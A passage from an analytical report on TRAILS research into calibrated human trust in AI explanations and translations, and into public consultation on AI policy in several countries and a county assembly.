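### Gist and verbatim

Even if a system has become more trustworthy, its users see only its output, not the change in its training, and have to decide what that output means. The sense-making thrust approaches this problem through fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that Reyna helped develop. It holds that people store information in several forms at once, including the exact details (verbatim) and the bottom-line meaning (gist). When people make decisions, they prefer the simplest gist that still separates their options, such as "some risk" versus "no risk". Experts rely on gist more than novices do because they know which details matter.

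Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, describes programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless. One program is right 52.4 percent of the time and another 26.7 percent. A novice who compares only these figures picks the first. An expert who knows that the two classes are equally common sees that the first is no better than flipping a coin, while the second becomes 73.3 percent accurate if you reverse its answers.

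Broniatowski uses this theory to distinguish between explaining a system and interpreting it. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning in terms of the person's goals and the system's purpose. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be irregular fuel flow, but the interpretation for the driver is that the car should go to a mechanic.

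His main example is a landlord's software that rejects a rental applicant. With some invented numbers, an explanation might run as follows. The program starts at −1, adds 0.8 for each year of rental history and 0.2 for each $1,000 of monthly income, and converts the total into a probability of success. An applicant with no rental history and an income of $3,000 gets −0.4, which converts to 0.40, and the landlord requires 0.60. An interpretation would be that the landlord sees her as a risk because she has never rented before, and that two years of renting elsewhere would probably change the answer. (Her score would rise to 0.77.)

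The interpretation is more useful to the applicant because she can act on it, though it also makes the rule sound reasonable. Broniatowski writes that the solution is for her to establish a rental history, not to change the algorithm. But she can't get a history until someone rents to her, and a tenants' group might well want to change the algorithm. The group would need the weights to check the interpretation and argue for a change. US credit law similarly requires lenders to accurately describe the factors they considered when they turn someone down.

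*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment to test the still untested hypothesis that explanation and interpretation affect decisions separately. Medical students, residents and senior physicians would each assess eight hypothetical emergency patients, with or without advice from one of two models on whether to withhold antibiotics. Some would receive a verbatim account of the model, and others a gist written from a computer scientist's or a clinician's point of view. The researchers expected people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it was wrong. As of June 2025, they had not yet finished the scenarios or run a pilot.

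TRAILS researchers plan to measure, among other things, how often people agree with a model, which they expect to happen more when the model is interpretable and explainable. This measure is risky because people may also agree with a wrong model if its explanation is convincing.

### How to measure appropriate trust

To avoid this trap, researchers record separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Alice follows all 80 and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben follows 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both follow the system's advice 80 times, but Ben follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, 80 percent, so he can't tell them apart.

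*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice with 240 participants, sorts decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. People decide correctly when they follow right advice or override wrong advice, and make mistakes otherwise. A single accuracy score can hide these differences. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, someone who accepts all its advice will also be right 95 percent of the time without exercising any judgment.

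Strictly speaking, this measures reliance, which is behavior, while trust is an attitude. People sometimes rely on a system they don't trust because they have no alternative, so a good study also includes questions about what they think of it.

### Sharing a translation you can't read

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, used both kinds of measure in an experiment that TRAILS helped fund. They recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and analyzed the answers of 72. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with machine translations into Spanish, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Bilingual annotators had judged half of them safe. Participants decided once on their own and then again with one of four kinds of help:

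- colored highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish;
- a short written assessment by a language model;
- a back-translation, which turns the Spanish back into English;
- a table of questions about the content, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation, so that mismatches stand out.

If sharing a translation counts as relying on it, the results show how well people told good translations from bad ones. The last column gives participants' average answer when asked whether they would use that kind of help again, which the researchers treated as a measure of trust.

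| Help | Shared good translations | Shared faulty translations | Gap (points) | Trust in the help (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all groups) | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 | – |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 45.4% | 29.9 | 3.89 |
| Written assessment | 70.9% | 31.9% | 39.0 | 4.11 |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 37.8% | 42.7 | 4.06 |
| Question table | 84.8% | 31.3% | 53.5 | 4.22 |

Without help, people shared almost half of the faulty translations. Every kind of help widened the gap, though the improvement in accuracy from highlights was not statistically significant. One participant pointed out that highlighting a Spanish word is useless to someone who doesn't know what it means. Even with the question table, people shared nearly a third of the faulty translations.

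Ki and colleagues rank the question table as the most effective, partly because its group was more accurate to begin with. Those participants were right 65.9 percent of the time before they saw any help and 76.5 percent afterward. The back-translation group improved slightly more, from 60.3 percent to 71.6 percent. Each group had only 18 people, so on this evidence the two methods are about equally good, and back-translation is easier to provide.

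People trusted the written assessments about as much as back-translation, but the assessments improved accuracy only half as much, by 5.9 points. They also led people to change a right answer to a wrong one most often, in 13.3 percent of decisions, compared with 7.2 percent for back-translation. In about two thirds of those cases, people rejected a translation that was fine. They were relying too much on the assessment and too little on the translation, so researchers studying "trust in AI" have to specify which AI they mean.

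### Visitors looking for a lost item

Another program provided the feedback in that experiment, but in a second one with TRAILS funding, people learned from their own mistakes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. For each of four messages, they saw the Spanish and an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two photographs matched the message. They then found out whether they had chosen correctly.

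The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained errors, and the kind of error depended on the visitor's group. One group saw clumsy English that didn't affect the choice, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Another saw errors of meaning that didn't affect it either. The third saw errors that pointed to the wrong picture. For example, in one message the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages on the floor by an elevator, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which fits a photograph of sticky notes.

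The misleading errors cut the odds of a correct choice to about a ninth (a coefficient of −2.18 on the log-odds scale). Visitors who knew Spanish well were unaffected. The others were misled, and even those with some Spanish did not detect the errors in meaning. The kind of error did not significantly affect people's confidence in their choices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language over-rely on translations mainly because they have no way to check them, not because they assume the translations are right.

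At the end, visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 after misleading errors and 2.81 after clumsy English. Xiao and colleagues take the drop after misleading errors as a sign that brief, safe experience of failure can make people reconsider their reliance. That is plausible, but the effect is small. The test they report implies that the kind of error explains about 2.5 percent of the variation in willingness. Harmless awkward wording also lowered willingness at least as much as errors that sent people to the wrong place, which isn't quite what appropriate trust requires. People may need practice with fluent mistakes in particular, because these are more dangerous.

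### Explanations that persuade without informing

Developers can increase trust in an AI system by improving it, but it takes less work to leave the system unchanged and explain it more persuasively. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's reported trust in an AI system by 0.39 standard deviations. This increase was accompanied by a stronger feeling of understanding. Neither rating measures whether people became better at telling when the system was wrong.

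In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues varied whether a dermatology AI was right. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used the tool, which explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a persuasive explanation increased laypeople's trust in the diagnosis whether or not it was correct. A co-author quoted in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* said that people with the least medical knowledge were the most likely to be misled. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw the diagnosis without an explanation. The article also reports that users often found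 vague rationales more convincing.

This problem particularly affects the sense-making thrust. Broniatowski's report recommends that systems communicate the gist, and cites research in which doing so increased trust, confidence and understanding. But a system can also communicate the gist of a wrong diagnosis, and a clear, memorable gist may do more damage than a page of coefficients that nobody reads. The advice is sound only if researchers also test it on wrong outputs and count it as a success when people reject them.

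In the dermatology study, people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, so an interface could ask for a first guess before showing any advice. Participants in Ki and colleagues' experiment always made a first guess, so someone who sees a translation and a reassuring assessment together, as they might in an ordinary app, could be easier to mislead than those participants were.

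### Two projects under way

Two of the seed grants from August 2026 address these questions. In one, Broniatowski and Reyna are using reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to study why people react differently to the same event. They will examine how people's values shape their views of risk and responsibility. According to Ventsias, they will also test whether explanations tailored to different worldviews rebuild trust better than detailed technical information. But if a hospital's system has missed several cancers and nobody has fixed it, an explanation that restores patients' trust by appealing to their values would make them less safe. The project would be more informative if it compared systems that developers have repaired with systems they haven't.

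In the other project, Julia Mendelsohn and Charlotte Vaughn of Maryland are analyzing how people write about AI in open-ended survey answers. Vaughn also worked on the museum experiment. The two plan to use computational linguistics to find patterns in how people express confidence, uncertainty and concern, and to build tools for measuring trust across communities. Written answers can capture mixed feelings that a single rating on a five-point scale misses, such as trusting a chatbot to draft a letter but not to read an X-ray.

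## How to involve the public in governing AI

Governments also invite the public to submit written comments on planned AI policies. Susan Ariel Aaronson, who leads the participatory governance thrust at TRAILS, and several colleagues have studied who sends these comments and what officials do with them.

### Five questions and a scale

Her group asks the same five questions about every consultation:

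1. How and when did the government approach its citizens?
2. What did it give them to read so that they could offer informed advice?
3. Did it try to reach a broad range of people and make it possible for them to comment?
4. Who took part?
5. Did it show that it had used their comments?

The researchers look for answers mainly in public documents. They also rate each government on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), which trains people who run consultations. The scale resembles Arnstein's ladder but leaves out the rungs for sham participation. It has five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Aaronson's group added "acknowledge" and "respond" in the middle. The table gives the group's test for each level, illustrated by an invented city considering face recognition for its police.

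| Level | Test | In the example, the city... |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Did the government explain the issue before it published its policy? | publishes the software's error rates |
| Consult | Did it ask both organizations and ordinary citizens for comments? | opens an online comment form |
| Acknowledge | Did it acknowledge the comments? | summarizes what 200 residents wrote |
| Respond | Did it explain how comments influenced the result? | explains that it dropped live scanning because residents objected |
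| Involve | Did it work directly with the public throughout? | meets residents at every stage |
| Collaborate | Did it set the initial direction with the public and show that it used their concerns? | drafts the rules with a residents' panel |
| Empower | Did it leave the final decision to the public? | holds a binding vote |

In IAP2's own version, a government that consults people already promises to tell them how their input influenced the decision. The two extra levels make it easier to see which governments asked for comments but never responded to them.

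### National AI strategies

*Missing Persons* (Aaronson and Zable, 2023) applied this method to national AI strategies, in which governments set out their plans for AI research, investment and regulation. The study started with 68 countries and the European Union. By October 2022, 43 of these 69 had a strategy, but only 18 had tried to involve their citizens in developing it, and 13 had openly invited comments. Four governments (Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay) gave evidence that comments had shaped the final text. The paper's summary counts all four among the 13, but Germany consulted only organizations, so just three of the open consultations produced such evidence.

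India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru invited comments only after releasing their finished strategies, which was too late for them to matter. France received 2,407 contributions and summarized them, but did not indicate how it had responded to specific ones. Uruguay received only 28, and an official replied to each, describing how the government would use it.

Chile was the only country to reach the "involve" level, and no country reached "collaborate". Chile began with a group of experts, published a preliminary outline, and held webinars and regional round tables before its formal consultation. Officials then added new objectives, including some on regulating personal data.

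### The American consultation on open models

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president on technology policy, to consult the public about AI models with openly available weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model, which helps researchers and small companies but also people who want to misuse it.

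Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, examined NTIA's call for public comments. NTIA allowed five weeks for responses and published nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only one or two. Of the 326 comments, 241 came from individuals. Of these individuals, 81 were anonymous, and Aaronson judged that most of the named ones had a direct stake in the subject. Very few consumers wrote in. She found little sign that NTIA had publicized the call beyond the official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks, though she adds that the agency had no duty to record all its outreach.

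Aaronson says NTIA's final report in July 2024 gave no details of the public's response. She tried to ask the agency why, and officials agreed to a discussion but then canceled it.

She did find one sign that NTIA had listened. In a speech before the deadline, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, said it had already learned to compare the risks of open models with risks that exist anyway, and had heard that openness is a matter of degree. The final report also described many benefits of open models, which most commenters supported, but this doesn't show influence because NTIA might have reached the same conclusion without the comments.

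### Australia and Colombia

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), which TRAILS helped fund, compares the American consultation with one in Australia on responsible AI and one in Colombia on a national AI roadmap. It reports that less than one percent of the population responded in each country. The actual shares were far below one percent, based on rounded population figures.

| Country | Comment period | Comments | Population | Share of population | One comment for every... |
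|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Feb. 20 – Mar. 27, 2024 | 326 | 340 million | 0.0001% | 1,040,000 people |
| Colombia | Jan. 29 – Feb. 6, 2024 | 73 | 52 million | 0.00014% | 710,000 people |
| Australia | June 1 – Aug. 4, 2023 | 510 | 27 million | 0.0019% | 53,000 people |

One percent of Americans would be 3.4 million people, about 10,000 times the number of comments NTIA received. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), which publicized the paper, gives a more accurate figure for the share of Americans who commented, "far less than 0.01%".

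Colombia's consultation was especially rushed. The science ministry released its draft two days before the comment period but did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. More than half of the 73 respondents were academics. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed.

Australia made more effort. Besides taking written comments, the government held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 round tables with 204. During the consultation, an official inquiry published its report on Robodebt, a program that had used automation to demand welfare repayments unlawfully. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to comment.

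### Whether Australia listened

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This verdict is too harsh for Australia, which published an interim response in January 2024 that described what people had said and linked their concerns to specific measures. After submissions called for specialized oversight, for example, the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI guardrails and promised to consider a permanent one. It also responded to suggestions from individual submissions, including an anonymous one.

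In the 2023 study, a government passed the "respond" test if it explained how public input had influenced the result. Australia did that at least in part. Germany passed on weaker evidence. It never said how it had used the comments, but it summarized them at such length that Aaronson and Zable inferred that they mattered. By 2025 the test was stricter and required a government to have changed its policy. George Washington University still credits Australia with limited adjustments. But the expert group lasted only until September 2024, and a panel of experts doesn't give ordinary citizens a continuing role.

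The stricter test is also flawed. A government can respond to someone's bad proposal by rejecting it and explaining why. It can also rewrite its policy to suit the technology companies that commented, which may not serve anyone else.

To show that comments changed a policy, researchers need a draft from before the consultation so they can compare it with the final text and match each change to the comments that asked for it. In Colombia, Aaronson and Moreno found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and highlighted no changes that came from the public. The ministry told them by email that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the reply they quote includes no examples of specific changes. Australia's discussion paper contained questions instead of a proposed policy, so there was less to compare.

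Even a change that matches what the public asked for could have another cause, such as lobbying or a decision that officials had already made. Dated internal drafts and interviews with the officials would help rule these out. It would also help to know whether anyone powerful opposed the change, since officials who side with scattered individuals against a well-organized industry have probably listened to those individuals.

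### A larger response in Canada

In October 2025, Canada held a 30-day "national sprint" to prepare a new AI strategy. More than 11,000 people responded, according to *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. That is about one Canadian in 3,800, or roughly 14 times the Australian rate.

This didn't satisfy the critics. More than 160 organizations and experts signed an open letter of protest. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objected that 30 days was too short for the people AI affects most, that the survey questions prioritized economic benefits, and that AI, rather than public officials, was assessing the answers. The law professor Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that critics also complained that the government's 28-member task force had no one from civil society groups. They said they would boycott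 the process and set up their own "People's Consultation on AI." Scassa notes that the government's summary of the responses doesn't mention the controversy. High turnout evidently doesn't produce trust if people think the questions favor one answer.

### Open calls and assemblies chosen by lot

Aaronson's group repeatedly criticizes governments for failing to hear from a broad cross-section of the public. One objection is that an open call can never produce a representative sample, because only people who hear about it and care enough to write will respond. But officials don't need a representative sample if they are looking for information. If an insurer points out that a proposed rule contradicts an existing one, it doesn't matter how many others noticed. Unlike a random sample, an open call also lets anyone comment.

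The objection holds when officials use comments to gather information, but not when they treat them as a measure of public opinion. Most people who wrote to NTIA supported open models, but in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, only 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47 percent were opposed. Poor outreach can also deprive officials of information. If consumers never hear about a call for comments, the government may miss a problem that only they have noticed.

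A citizens' assembly is one way to get a more representative group. Organizers choose people at random, adjust the selection so the group resembles the population, and give the members time to study a question and make recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent assembly of this kind in the United Kingdom.

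Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a civic assembly on its own use of AI in spring 2026. Civic Genius, the organizer, mailed 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social service organizations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. It selected 40 residents, most of whom took part, according to Barrett and Greene, who write about state and local government. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 met. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that over three weekends the participants approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, on subjects including privacy, human oversight and environmental effects. The assembly also asked the county to train its staff, report regularly on AI and keep involving residents in basic decisions, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for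 local government*.

The county has about 860,000 residents, so the assembly's 29 members are about one in 30,000. That rate is less than twice Australia's, which shows how little one can learn from a participation rate. The assembly stands out for how the organizers chose its members and how long the members worked. New America counts more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 34 per member.

Assemblies also have weaknesses. Although people are invited by lottery, those who agree to give up three weekends probably care more about the subject than their neighbors do. Twenty-nine people are also too few to measure public opinion, since even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, partly solved this problem by surveying 734 residents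 about their current views, in addition to having a varied group of 40 citizens drawn by lot study the question and reach conclusions.

Officials can ignore an assembly as easily as they ignore written comments. The Snohomish assembly presented its report to the county council in July 2026, and council members said they would consider adopting the recommendations into law. A government could combine the two methods by collecting arguments through an open call and asking an assembly to weigh them, but it would still have to publish its response.

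### Recommendations

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno list seven recommendations for governments, although the summary refers to eight. Governments should teach people about AI with plain materials such as short videos, keep a permanent comment portal with a contact person, and advertise calls for comment through trusted voices, including celebrities. They should also hold regular online town halls, try methods such as policy hackathons, make a special effort to reach people without reliable internet access, and respond to what people tell them. *Meaningful Engagement*, their comparison of Canada with the other three countries, adds that every government department should have an ombudsperson to investigate and resolve complaints about its policies.

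The ombudsperson may be the most useful of these ideas because it makes a particular person responsible for answering the public. Advertising could bring in many more comments, but officials could still leave them unread.

Aaronson and Moreno also suggest using language models to summarize large numbers of comments, which is close to what the CCLA objected to in Canada. Officials could partly address this objection by publishing the original comments, so that anyone can check whether a summary left out an unwelcome argument. Canada has since released the raw data from its consultation, according to Scassa.

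### What the studies show about trust

Aaronson and her coauthors argue that governments build trust when they consult people and lose it when they ignore them, but none of the studies measures this. The researchers examined documents and lists of commenters and did not survey people before and after a consultation. When Aaronson writes that NTIA's actions are unlikely to build trust, she is inferring this from other research.

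*Lost in Translation* cites surveys by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. On average, only 32 percent of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. This suggests widespread doubt about consultations but doesn't show whether better ones would reduce it. The paper also cites an experiment in which more than 80 percent of participants felt "more heard" in an AI-assisted group discussion than in an ordinary chat room. A government could engage in participation washing by using such a tool to make people feel heard while ignoring their views.

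A better test would need a comparison group. Aaronson describes a suitable model. Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,000 social media users from 32 countries to discuss online bullying and harassment, and a similar number of people answered the same questionnaires without joining the discussions. A government could assign some people at random to a consultation, show others only its published replies, and give a third group nothing. The second group would matter most, because nearly everyone will be outside the consultation.

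The questionnaire should ask about trust in AI and trust in government separately. Someone who trusts a regulator may feel safer using a chatbot the regulator has approved, but may also stop using a chatbot if the regulator warns against it.

### Putting principles into practice in local government

The national studies deal mostly with strategies and broad policies, but a county also has to decide whether a particular program may screen benefit applications or summarize police reports. A TRAILS seed project from August 2026 examines such decisions. Joseph Dunne, a public policy researcher at GW, is working with Katie Shilton and Jwan Khisro of Maryland on case studies of local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C. According to Ventsias, they will look at how officials define trustworthy AI, involve the public in decisions about using it, and handle accountability problems. The team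 plans to turn the results into practical guidance for cities and counties nationwide.

Researchers can follow a decision more closely through case studies than by reviewing published documents. If residents object to a system at a public meeting, the researchers can ask officials what they did next and check the contract to see whether anything changed. Studying a few places in one region can't show how common such changes are, and officials who agree to take part may be unusually proud of their record. The guidance will be more useful if it includes a case in which residents persuaded a government not to buy a system and one in which they tried to but failed.
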